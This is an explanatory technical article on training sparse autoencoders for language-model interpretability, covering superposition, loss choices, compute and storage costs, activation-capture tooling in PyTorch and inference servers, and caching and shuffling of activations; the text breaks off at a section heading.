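# The engineering work of training sparse autoencoders and building interpretability tools

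## What a sparse autoencoder is and what it takes to train one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It turns each internal state of the larger model into a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope each direction stands for something a person can name, such as Korean text, legal language or a bug in code. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its inner parts. Teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have trained SAEs on their own companies' models. The equations fit on a few lines, and most of the work is in running the larger model over billions of words, moving and storing the results, and getting training to work when the list of directions is very long.

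### Activations and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP block, which works on one token at a time. Both blocks read from a running vector, called the residual stream, and add their results to it. A site is the combination of a model, a layer and the point in that layer where activations are read. One example is the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, where each activation has 3,584 numbers.

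Those numbers come without labels. A single neuron, one entry of the vector inside an MLP block, is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's October 2023 summary, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

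The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (roughly, concepts) than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in tiny networks that had to fit five artificial features into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, in a pentagon.

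Features whose directions are not perpendicular interfere with each other. One reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, and neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. A feature at strength 1 therefore also shows up at strength cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on each of its neighbours. On the two directions further round it shows up at −0.81, which a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) removes. A false reading of 0.31 does little harm if two features are rarely present together, which is why sparse features can share space and dense ones cannot. Real models also have far more than two dimensions. A space of n dimensions holds only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

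It is less certain how far this carries over from toy networks, as Elhage and colleagues themselves said. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition on their own, because they also appear when perpendicular feature directions don't line up with the neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) build this point into their definition of superposition in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

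In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried to build models without polysemantic neurons, even training some in which only one neuron is active at a time. The neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain why with a small calculation. Suppose one on-off neuron has to help predict the next token from four mutually exclusive features. The average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.8 if the neuron is active on only one feature, and ln 2 ≈ 0.7 if it is active on two. Training for prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, and the group turned to taking models apart after training.

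### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Training an SAE is a search for the feature directions. Let $x$ be an activation of $d$ numbers, and let the dictionary have $m$ latents, with $m$ usually much larger than $d$. The encoder and decoder are

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder multiplies $x$ by an $m \times d$ matrix, adds a bias and applies a function $\sigma$ that leaves most of the $m$ results at zero. Each remaining number $z_i$ gives the strength of latent $i$ on this token. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

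$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is that latent's direction. Only the active latents contribute to the sum, and their average number per token is the dictionary's L0.

Training minimises a loss with two parts, an error and a charge for activity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

If nothing encourages sparsity, a dictionary much wider than the activation could copy the activation perfectly without helping to explain it. There are three common ways to encourage sparsity.

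- The L1 penalty, from the original recipe, uses a ReLU for $\sigma$ and sets $S(z) = \sum_i |z_i|$. It charges for the strength of latents as well as their number, so training shrinks every active latent below its proper value.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty altogether. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, adopted it partly because it lets the engineer choose L0 directly instead of hunting for the right $\lambda$.
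- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged and zeroes the rest. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, penalise the number of active latents itself, using an approximate gradient (a straight-through estimator) because a count has no useful slope.

Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructs activations better than the L1 recipe at equal sparsity, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU does better than TopK on Gemma 2 9B. Shi and colleagues caution that such rankings depend on how each group trains and evaluates its autoencoders. TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, while JumpReLU can use more for a complicated token.

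An SAE's encoder can recover thousands or millions of numbers from a few thousand with a single matrix multiplication. This is possible only because the recovered numbers are sparse, meaning that most of them are zero. Even then, the exact version of the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful, iterative methods before choosing the SAE, partly because it copes with very large datasets. They also chose it because its encoder closely resembles the model's own MLP layers, whereas an iterative method might find features that the model itself has no way to use.

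None of this guarantees that a latent matches a feature. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released SAEs with more than 30 million latents in total and noted that many of these probably overlap.

### From a one-layer model to Claude and GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and they closely studied one with 4,096. In its summary of the work, Anthropic wrote that the main obstacle was now "engineering rather than science".

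In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they had trained SAEs of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The largest was 256 times as wide as the widest SAE of the year before, but the method was still a ReLU encoder, a linear decoder and an L1 penalty. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. The team chose to train on the residual stream partly because it is narrower than the MLP layer and so takes less compute. In the same year, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE of 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

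Anthropic described the move to Sonnet as an engineering problem and also a scientific risk, because a large model might have behaved quite differently from a toy one. Finding millions of readable latents removed much of that risk, but the engineering problem grew. Anthropic estimated that finding a full set of Sonnet's features with the same technique would take far more computation than training Sonnet had.

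Members of the interpretability team later discussed this in a recording that Strad, a technology worker, summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum. They called the mathematics of the SAE relatively simple and said it carries over well to larger models. The infrastructure was harder to scale. Their early SAEs ran on one GPU, but the commercial-scale ones needed many, so the team had to work out how to divide an SAE's parameters among them. Shuffling the training data was a minor chore at small scale but became a bottleneck as the data grew to petabytes, until it was worth stopping to design a new method.

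### The stages of the work

The steps are the same for a toy model and a frontier one.

1. Run the model on text. Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, occupied eight GPUs in the set-up that Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes, and at an unoptimised 100 tokens per second the 3 billion tokens the company wanted would have taken about a year.
2. Capture the activations at the chosen site. Fast inference software splits long texts and merges unrelated ones, so engineers have to trace each vector back to its token, and they have to copy the vectors off the GPU without stalling the model.
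3. Store and shuffle them. One layer of Kimi K2 Thinking filled about 33 terabytes (TB) even after compression, and the data must lose its original order before training so that the SAE does not pick up patterns from it.
4. Train the dictionary. A wide one outgrows a single GPU, and many of its latents can go dead, which means that they stop being active on any token.
5. Label and test the latents. Nobody can read through millions of them by hand, and Lieberum and colleagues note that the field has no agreed measure of a good SAE.

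### What one dictionary costs

A modest example of the work involved is training a dictionary of 16,384 latents on 4 billion tokens of text, at a site of width 3,584 in a 9-billion-parameter model. Lieberum and colleagues used these settings for their smallest dictionaries on Gemma 2 9B, although they stored each number in four bytes and this example assumes two.

A rule of thumb is enough to estimate the computation. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so running a network takes about two operations per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass that takes about twice as many, for a total of about six. *BARTER* (2026), a paper on efficient training, uses this count, and *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) gives the training rule as C = 6ND, for N parameters and D tokens.

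| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stored activations | 4 billion tokens × 3,584 numbers × 2 bytes | about 29 TB |
| Dictionary parameters | 2 matrices × 3,584 × 16,384 | about 117 million |
| Training the dictionary | 6 × 117 million × 4 billion | about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations |
| Running the whole model | 2 × 9 billion × 4 billion | about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations |

The last figure is an upper limit, because the text only has to pass through the layers below the site. For a site halfway up the model, the figure falls by about half, and running the model takes around thirteen times as much computation as training the dictionary. Stored at two bytes per number, the finished dictionary takes up about 235 megabytes, and the activations used to train it take up more than 100,000 times as much.

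Teams rarely know the best sparsity in advance, so they usually train several SAEs on the same site and compare them. If they run the model again for each SAE, they repeat the larger part of the computation every time. Training ten SAEs of this size would take about 7.5 × 10²⁰ operations with a separate full run of the model for each, but about 1 × 10²⁰ if they shared one set of saved activations. Lieberum and colleagues shared data in this way, with several training jobs drawing batches from the same servers, and released over 2,000 SAEs. They estimated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than generating them again.

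The balance of computation changes with width. Templeton and colleagues point out that the computation needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. By the counting rule above, training the dictionary takes as much computation as a full run of the 9-billion-parameter model at roughly 420,000 latents, and the million-latent dictionaries in *Gemma Scope* take about two and a half times as much as the run. The gap is wider in some work on image generators. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) lists about 11 GPU-hours for generating the images and extracting activations, and about 672 for training the SAEs. Those 672 hours cover every SAE configuration in the paper, though, so much of the imbalance comes from reusing the same activations.

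The size of the stored data depends only on the site and the number of tokens, so the same 29 TB can train a dictionary of 16,000 latents or a million. Wider dictionaries usually need more text, though. Lieberum and colleagues used 16 billion tokens for their million-latent SAEs, which would take about 115 TB to store for a single site at two bytes per number.

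## Reading activations out of a running model

A language model normally discards its activations once later layers have used them, so training a dictionary requires copying them before then. This takes a few lines of Python for a small model on one GPU, but for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire had to modify the server software that runs the model.

### Hooks in PyTorch

Developers write most open language models in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks. A PyTorch model is a tree of modules. The whole model is one module, which contains a module for each layer, and each layer contains smaller modules. A hook is a function that an engineer attaches to a module. Each time the module runs, PyTorch calls the hook with the module's input and output.

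```python
import torch
from torch import nn

net = nn.Sequential(nn.Linear(5, 10), nn.ReLU(), nn.Linear(10, 2))
saved = []

def save(module, inputs, output):
    saved.append(output.detach().cpu())

handle = net[1].register_forward_hook(save)
net(torch.rand(3, 5))
handle.remove()

print(saved[0].shape)    # torch.Size([3, 10])
```

This network has three modules in a row, and the hook is on the middle one (number 1, since Python counts from zero). Running the network on three random inputs calls `save` once, with a row of ten numbers for each input. The `detach` call drops the records that PyTorch keeps for training, and `cpu` copies the numbers to main memory if they are on a GPU. If `save` returned a tensor, PyTorch would pass it on in place of the module's real output, so researchers can also use hooks to change a model's activations.

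A hook of this kind can reach values that enter or leave a module, but not values that the module computes and uses internally, as Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*. Attention weights are often among these internal values. Module names can also cause trouble, because software for training on several GPUs wraps the model in extra modules, which changes the names. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes a tool that removes these wrappers before attaching its hooks.

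### Hugging Face, TransformerLens and nnsight

The main ways to read activations from a real language model are plain hooks on a Hugging Face model, TransformerLens and nnsight. Each example below reads the residual stream after the sixth layer of GPT-2, a small open model from 2019.

```python
# Plain hook on the Hugging Face model
model.transformer.h[5].register_forward_hook(save)

# TransformerLens
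logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(text)
x = cache["blocks.6.hook_in"]

# nnsight
with model.trace(text):
    x = model.transformer.h[5].output.save()
```

TransformerLens reads the vector as the input to the seventh layer, which is the same thing as the output of the sixth.

Hugging Face's Transformers library supplies PyTorch code for a wide range of open models. In October 2026 it added Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Plain hooks therefore work on models of any size, provided the engineer has enough GPUs to load them, but the engineer has to look up the module names for each architecture and write the code for batching and saving. The library can also return the residual stream at every layer without hooks, but it keeps everything on the GPU until the whole batch is finished. Yu and colleagues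 ran out of memory using this option at a batch size of 64.

TransformerLens gives the same names to the same parts of every model, so analysis code written for one also runs on another. Up to version 2, it did this by rebuilding each model inside one shared transformer implementation with named hook points. Larson (2026), its main maintainer, explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the project gave this up because someone had to reimplement every new architecture, any difference from the original could be a bug, and support fell behind the models people wanted to study. Version 2.0 covered roughly two dozen model families.

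Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps the Hugging Face model and wraps it. An adapter for each architecture maps the model's modules onto standard parts, such as embedding, attention and MLP, and attaches hook points with uniform names. The release supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models.

Writing an adapter is less work than rebuilding a model, but it still requires knowledge of the architecture. According to the TransformerLens reference pages, Baichuan models pack the query, key and value weights of attention into one matrix, which the adapter has to handle. For Apertus models, the adapter switches to a simpler attention method that makes the attention weights available to hooks. Contributors then run tests that compare the wrapped model's outputs with the original's. Larson is working on a tool that would use Claude to draft new adapters.

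Version 3.0 also stopped altering a model's weights by default. Earlier versions merged normalisation parameters into neighbouring weights and centred some other weights. This made certain analyses easier but changed the activations, so an SAE trained on the altered model may not fit the original. Projects that rely on the old behaviour can switch it back on, according to the TransformerLens migration guide. The old setting for spreading a model over several GPUs did not carry over, but Larson planned to work out a replacement in the months after the release.

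nnsight keeps the original model and its names. The user opens a `trace` block and writes ordinary Python about internal values as if they already existed, and the library runs that code in step with the forward pass. According to nnsight's package page for version 0.8.4, from November 2026, it works with any PyTorch model, so a new architecture doesn't need an adapter. It can also trace the code inside a module, where plain hooks can't reach.

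With `remote=True`, the same block runs on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that Northeastern University developed with the Delta supercomputing cluster in Illinois. Many users share models that are already loaded, and some jobs last only a fraction of a second, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Access is free for researchers and educational users who have a US affiliation or collaborator. The models listed in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* include Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights alone take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

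NDIF is better suited to experiments than to collecting training data in bulk. Downloading 33 TB, the size of Goodfire's compressed data, would take about three days over a 1 Gbps connection, plus the time to compute the activations on shared machines.

These tools also slow the model down. Yu and colleagues put seven hooks on every layer of three models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters and copied all the results to main memory. The average overhead was 47% with plain hooks and 62% with nnsight. A single SAE needs only one site, so its hook should slow the model much less.

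### Inference servers, prefill and decode

Using the Transformers library to run the model usually adds far more time than the hooks do. Companies that offer models to the public use inference servers, programs that keep GPUs busy by handling many requests together. vLLM and SGLang are two of the leading open-source ones.

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in for capturing activations in vLLM, and compared its speed with that of other tools. Each tool generated 1,000 completions with a 30-billion-parameter model on one GPU while saving one layer's activations for every token. The plug-in was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face hooks, 10.6 times as fast as nnsight's version for vLLM and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without capture.

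The institute had tuned its plug-in on the same computing cluster, which may have given the plug-in an advantage. A development version of nnsight already matched the plug-in on one GPU but was 1.9 times slower on four. Several versions of nnsight have been released since then, so the 10.6 figure is probably out of date.

The test also involved generating text, which training an SAE does not require. A server handles each request in two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together, which keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy. In decode, it generates its answer one token at a time, and each pass spends most of its time reading from memory. SAE training needs only prefill, because it uses activations on text that already exists. A team that wants activations on the model's own writing can generate the text first and later run it through the model as a prompt.

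### Why hooks break inside a server

Continuous batching is one of the optimisations that make servers fast but cause problems for hooks. At every forward pass, the server forms a new batch from whatever tokens are waiting. It lays them end to end in a single tensor with one row per token, as Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) describe in *ORIGAMI*. If texts of 5, 3 and 7 tokens share a pass, a hook receives 15 rows, and nothing in the tensor shows that the second text starts at row 6. vLLM-Lens uses the server's metadata to work out which rows belong to which request.

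Chunked prefill splits a long prompt over several passes, which limits the memory each pass needs. With chunks of 4,096 tokens, a 10,000-token document takes three passes. Row 100 of the second chunk is token 4,196 of the document, so the hook has to add the chunk's starting position to the row number to get the token's position in the document.

With prefix caching, a server can reuse its earlier work when two prompts begin with the same text. The model doesn't process the reused tokens again, so an ordinary hook gets no activations for them. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a monitoring system that avoids this by reading only the last token of the prompt, which vLLM always computes. Training an SAE normally uses tokens from throughout the text, so engineers would have to turn the cache off or save activations alongside the cached data.

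Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weights across several GPUs. At the end of an MLP block, each GPU has a partial result for every token, and the GPUs add these together in a step called an all-reduce. A hook runs on every GPU, and if it reads the partial results, they still have to be summed later. The residual stream after the all-reduce is identical on every GPU, so vLLM-Lens captures from only one.

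Other values stay divided between the GPUs. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) collected attention queries and keys from a 35-billion-parameter model running on two GPUs. Each GPU saved the queries and keys for its own attention heads, and a later step joined the two halves. Some set-ups also divide the text itself, and *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) has to gather the pieces from all the GPUs to recover the full sequence.

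An ordinary hook does not run when the GPU replays a CUDA graph, because the hook is Python code. A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU operations that can be replayed without the CPU launching each one separately, which saves time when the operations are short. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) explains that vLLM records a graph for each batch size at start-up by running the model on dummy input. To capture activations, the engineer can switch CUDA graphs off, which slows decode, or write the capture as a GPU operation that becomes part of the recording. *Language Model Security Modules* uses such an operation, which writes to a fixed address in GPU memory.

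Servers may also store values differently from the Transformers library. vLLM keeps the residual stream as two tensors, which *VERS* (2026) has to add to get the full vector. Attention weights are harder to recover. Servers usually compute attention with FlashAttention, which works in small blocks and never writes the weights to the GPU's main memory, so Blum and colleagues wrote a modified version that saves the larger weights.

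### Capture tools for vLLM

vLLM has had its own way of saving activations since version 0.18.0. Before that, as Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, people either used the slower Transformers library or patched vLLM heavily and had to maintain the patch as vLLM changed.

The new feature reuses machinery from speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them. Some draft models take the large model's activations as input, so vLLM could already pass activations to a draft model. The feature adds a dummy draft model that only writes the activations it receives into the kind of cache vLLM uses for attention keys and values. vLLM already tracks which tokens each cache entry belongs to, so chunked prefill and prefix caching continue to work.

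Each request produces a file containing the prompt's tokens and their activations in order, so the user can trace each activation to its token. The feature saves activations only for prompts, which is all that SAE training needs. The first version could use several GPUs, but only on a single machine, and it blocked the server while writing each file.

The *vLLM-Lens* plug-in works across several machines but reads only the residual stream. The institute found that coding agents could add more hooks fairly easily, though they struggled to reason about vLLM's internals.

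Yu and colleagues designed their open-source tool, DMI-Lib, to avoid stalling the model. At each chosen point, a GPU operation copies the activation into a reserved area of GPU memory, and separate threads move it to main memory while the model keeps running. CUDA graphs can record the copy operation. In offline tests with the same seven hooks per layer, DMI-Lib added 0.4% to 6.8% overhead, compared with at least 34% for plain hooks.

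Those tests used chat data in which the answers were longer than the prompts, so much of the time was spent on decode. SAE training uses prefill, which produces activations much faster. In a prefill-only test, a small set of hooks added between 13% and 32% overhead. With all 325 hooks enabled, including those for attention weights, the overhead was between 575% and 726%, because the connection between GPU and CPU could not transfer the data fast enough. In such cases, users can choose whether DMI-Lib slows the model or skips some requests.

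Reading activations can also change the model's output slightly. GPU compilers often merge neighbouring operations, and a hook between two of them can prevent the merge and alter the rounding. In a test on a small Qwen3 model, Yu and colleagues found that capturing attention queries and keys changed the output in this way, while capturing the residual stream left it exactly the same.

Yu and colleagues tested an earlier version of IBM's plug-in, vLLM Hook, in which every hook made the model wait for a copy to main memory and prevented the use of CUDA graphs. That version took 10 to 15 times as long as plain vLLM to produce the first token of an answer. *vLLM Hook v1*, which Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) released in November 2026, keeps CUDA graphs on by default, and they report only a small slowdown in decoding.

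Blum and colleagues built ORIGAMI for companies that want to run interpretability tools, including trained SAEs, on models in public use. Running an SAE on one layer increased the average time between output tokens by 2.6% to 9.1%, and running SAEs on five layers increased it by 13.5% to 42.8%. Someone still has to place the hooks by hand for each new model architecture, which Blum and colleagues describe as relatively straightforward.

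### Goodfire's harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire collected its 3 billion activations with its own fork of SGLang because it judged that SGLang would need smaller changes than vLLM.

Goodfire simplified the job in two ways. First, it captured the residual stream just after the MLP block's output was added, when the GPUs had already combined their partial results. Each of the eight GPUs then held the complete vector, so Goodfire didn't need code to assemble it. Second, it ran only prefill, with any model-written text generated beforehand. CUDA graphs mainly help with decode, so it left out support for them.

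Goodfire still had to move the activations off the GPUs without stalling the model. The GPU, the link to main memory and the disk all work at different speeds, so Goodfire used a separate step for each.

1. During the forward pass, the server copies the activation to a staging buffer in GPU memory. This is quick because the data stays on the GPU and the buffer comes from memory set aside in advance. The server also adds a small record to a queue on the CPU side, with a reference to the copy, information about the tokens and a signal that shows when the copy is complete.
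2. A separate thread waits for the signal and then copies the activation to pinned memory. This is main memory that the operating system cannot move or swap to disk, so the GPU can transfer data to it directly and in the background.
3. Another thread takes the activations from pinned memory, groups and compresses them, and writes them to disk.

The thread that writes to disk also identifies where each activation came from. It splits each flattened batch back into separate texts. For a text that arrived in chunks, it calculates each token's position by adding the chunk's starting position to the token's position within the chunk. It then labels each piece with its text, token position and chunk number so that later programs can reassemble the document. Some of SGLang's metadata fields, including the one for sequence lengths, mean different things in prefill and decode, so the code has to account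 for the difference.

Goodfire reports processing 14,000 tokens per second on each eight-GPU node. The table shows how long 3 billion tokens would take at that speed and, for comparison, at two slower speeds.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Time for 3 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised example | 100 | 347 days |
| Simpler approach, ten nodes | about 5,000 in total | about a week |
| Goodfire's system, one node | 14,000 | 59.5 hours |
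| Goodfire's system, ten nodes | 140,000 in total | just under 6 hours |

The six-hour figure is correct and comes to about 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire's estimate of over a year for the unoptimised example is slightly too high. For the simpler approach, Goodfire gives only a time, close to a week on the same hardware. That implies about 500 tokens per second on each node, so Goodfire's system would be about 28 times as fast. Goodfire doesn't describe the simpler approach, so the comparison doesn't show how much faster its system is than vLLM's built-in extraction or another existing tool.

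Writing to disk was a modest part of the load. The activations for 3 billion tokens took up 33 TB after compression, or about 11 kilobytes per token, so a node had to write only about 150 megabytes per second. The write rate would increase in proportion to the number of layers captured.

Goodfire reported these figures itself, in a blog post that also recruits for the company. The design is credible because DMI-Lib moves its data in much the same way, and Yu and colleagues measured the overhead in detail. Goodfire later trained an SAE on the activations and used its latents to steer the model while it was reasoning.

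### What comes free, and up to what size

A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Up to roughly that size, plain hooks and nnsight work without special engineering, as does TransformerLens if it supports the architecture. For collecting activations from billions of tokens, vLLM's built-in extraction is faster.

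A machine with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of somewhat under 300 billion parameters at two bytes per parameter. vLLM's extraction still works at this size, but the server may pause to write files unless the user finds a faster way to save them.

Free tools can read activations from even larger models, but mainly for experiments. The UK AI Security Institute used vLLM-Lens to run three lie-detection probes on Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, over 371 samples in under four and a half minutes on 16 GPUs. But the plug-in sends the activations back with the model's response, a method Schmitt-Ulms rejected for vLLM's own feature because the data is too large. A prompt of about 8,000 tokens produces 268 megabytes of activations from just four layers of an 8-billion-parameter model.

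Collecting billions of tokens' worth of activations therefore stops being free at around 300 billion parameters, or somewhat higher if the weights are stored at less than two bytes per number. DMI-Lib is the closest free equivalent to Goodfire's system, but Yu and colleagues tested it only on models of up to 14 billion parameters. For larger models, engineers have to adapt a tool like DMI-Lib or modify a server themselves. By Goodfire's figures, collecting 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking on a single eight-GPU node would take two and a half days with its system and about ten weeks with the simpler approach.

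## Storing, shuffling and compressing activations

Engineers can supply an SAE with training activations in two ways. In on-the-fly training, they run the language model alongside the SAE and discard each batch of activations after use, which takes almost no disk space. With an activation cache, they run the model once, save the activations to disk, and train the SAE from the saved copy. A cache can save a lot of computation, but it may take up petabytes, and engineers have to read it quickly and in random order.

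### When a cache pays for itself

If training uses each activation only once, a cache is slower, because it adds writing and reading to the work of running the model. It pays off when training uses the same activations again. Suppose that computing a batch of activations takes time $g$, writing it takes $w$ and reading it back takes $r$. Using the batch $n$ times takes $ng$ on the fly and $g + w + nr$ with a cache, so the cache is faster when

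$$n > \frac{g + w}{g - r}.$$

If writing activations to the cache takes half as long as computing them, and reading them takes a tenth as long as computing them, the threshold is 1.5/0.9 ≈ 1.7 uses, so caching is faster from the second use. If reading takes as long as computing, caching is never faster.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) compares these speeds in the open-source library of the same name. The library trains cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), which are related to SAEs. Each CLT latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Reading activations from the cache was faster than computing them on the fly, and the cache only had to be built once. Several machines can build a cache in parallel, each processing part of the text. Fewer reuses are then needed to make up for the time spent waiting for the cache, but the total GPU time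 isn't reduced.

A team reuses activations when it trains one dictionary over several passes of the same data or, like Lieberum and colleagues, trains several dictionaries on the same site. Lieberum and colleagues would have favoured on-the-fly training if their disk space had been limited, their disks had been too slow, or they had known the right settings in advance. Draye and colleagues suggest on-the-fly training for quick trials of new designs, where a run may be too short to justify building a cache.

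One run of the model can also supply activations to many dictionaries without a cache if they all train at the same time. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained the SAEs for all the chosen layers of a model this way, and the whole project took 185 GPU-hours. But the team has to choose every setting before the run starts, and retraining an SAE that turns out badly means running the model again.

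### Petabytes on disk and a gigabyte a second

Lieberum and colleagues cached activations for Gemma Scope at four bytes per number. Eight billion activations from a single site of Gemma 2 9B took up about 110 terabytes (TB). The project covered three sites in every layer of two models and a few layers of a third, and stored about 22.5 petabytes (PB) in total. Its successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and reports storing about 110 PB, roughly five times as much. By comparison, Goodfire's activations from Kimi K2 Thinking took up 33 TB.

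Reading the data back is the harder problem. An SAE has only two large matrices, so each training step is short. It also trains on long vectors, whereas a language model trains on token numbers of a few bytes each. Lieberum and colleagues had to read more than 1 GiB per second from disk to keep a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B supplied. An activation at that site takes up 14,336 bytes, so 1 GiB per second is about 75,000 tokens per second, or 18 batches of 4,096. At that speed, reading 4 billion tokens takes about 15 hours. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) likewise reports that a machine with eight A100 GPUs needs well over 1 GB per second.

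Ten SAEs training on the same site would need ten times that speed if each read the disk separately. Lieberum and colleagues put servers between the disks and the training jobs. Each server reads one continuous slice of the data and keeps batches in memory, where any job can request them. As jobs take batches, the server replaces the oldest ones with new data. Some jobs fall behind because they crash or are training a wider SAE, so each job records which batches it has used, and the servers can go through the data again to supply the ones it missed. Different SAEs may therefore train on somewhat different data in a different order, which the team considered a minor drawback given the speed gained.

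### Why and how engineers shuffle

Activations from neighbouring tokens resemble each other because they come from the same text. A training batch of 4,096 activations taken in order from 2,048-token texts covers only two texts, so the SAE adjusts to the topics of those two at one step and of two others at the next. Shuffling gives each batch a better sample of the whole data set.

The simplest method is a shuffle buffer, a block of memory in which activations from many texts mix before training. *Breaking the Block* (2025) describes a common version:

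1. Run the model until the buffer is full.
2. Shuffle the buffer.
3. Train on half of its contents.
4. Refill the empty half with new activations and go back to step 2.

About half of a text's activations leave the buffer in the first round, a quarter in the second and an eighth in the third, so they are spread over many batches. A buffer of a million activations holds about 490 texts of 2,048 tokens, and a random batch of 4,096 contains about eight tokens from each. At the Gemma 2 9B site, a buffer of this size takes about 14 GB, which fits in an ordinary server's memory. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* also used a million-token buffer and found the result reasonably uniform.

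A buffer only mixes activations that are close together in the data. If the text starts with a billion tokens of code and continues with a billion tokens of news, the SAE will still train on all the code first. Engineers can easily prevent this by shuffling the documents before running the model, because a token of text takes up only a few bytes.

A full shuffle, in which any activation can end up anywhere, is much more work once the cache is larger than memory. Fetching single activations from random places on disk is slow, so engineers shuffle in several passes. For a 110 TB cache, the passes could work as follows.

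1. Many machines each read a share of the cache and assign every activation at random to one of 400 files.
2. Each file is now about 275 GB, small enough for a large server's memory. A machine loads it, shuffles it and writes it back.

Training then reads the files one after another. Each activation's file and its position in that file are random, so the final order is random too. If the files are still too large for memory, the machines split each one again the same way before the last step.

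Each shuffling pass reads and writes the whole cache. At 1 GiB per second, two passes over 100 TiB would take one machine almost five days. A hundred machines could finish in a little over an hour if the storage system could keep up. Shuffling a cache of several petabytes is a substantial distributed job, which is why it became a bottleneck for Anthropic's team.

Researchers disagree about how much shuffling matters. An early test by Conmy, on a one-layer model with texts of 128 tokens, suggested that shuffling the buffer was unimportant. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that shuffling was important for Pythia-2.8B with texts of 2,048 tokens. Text length may explain much of the difference, since an unshuffled batch of 4,096 activations would cover 32 of the short texts but only two of the long ones.

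It is less clear whether a full shuffle is better than a buffer. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in groups of about a million and guessed that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but they did not test this systematically. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used the same method for *Gemma Scope 2*. Poor mixing probably wastes computation. Tokens from the same text repeat some of the same information, so a poorly mixed batch provides less information than a well-mixed batch of the same size, and training needs more tokens to reach the same quality.

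### Replaying a smaller cache

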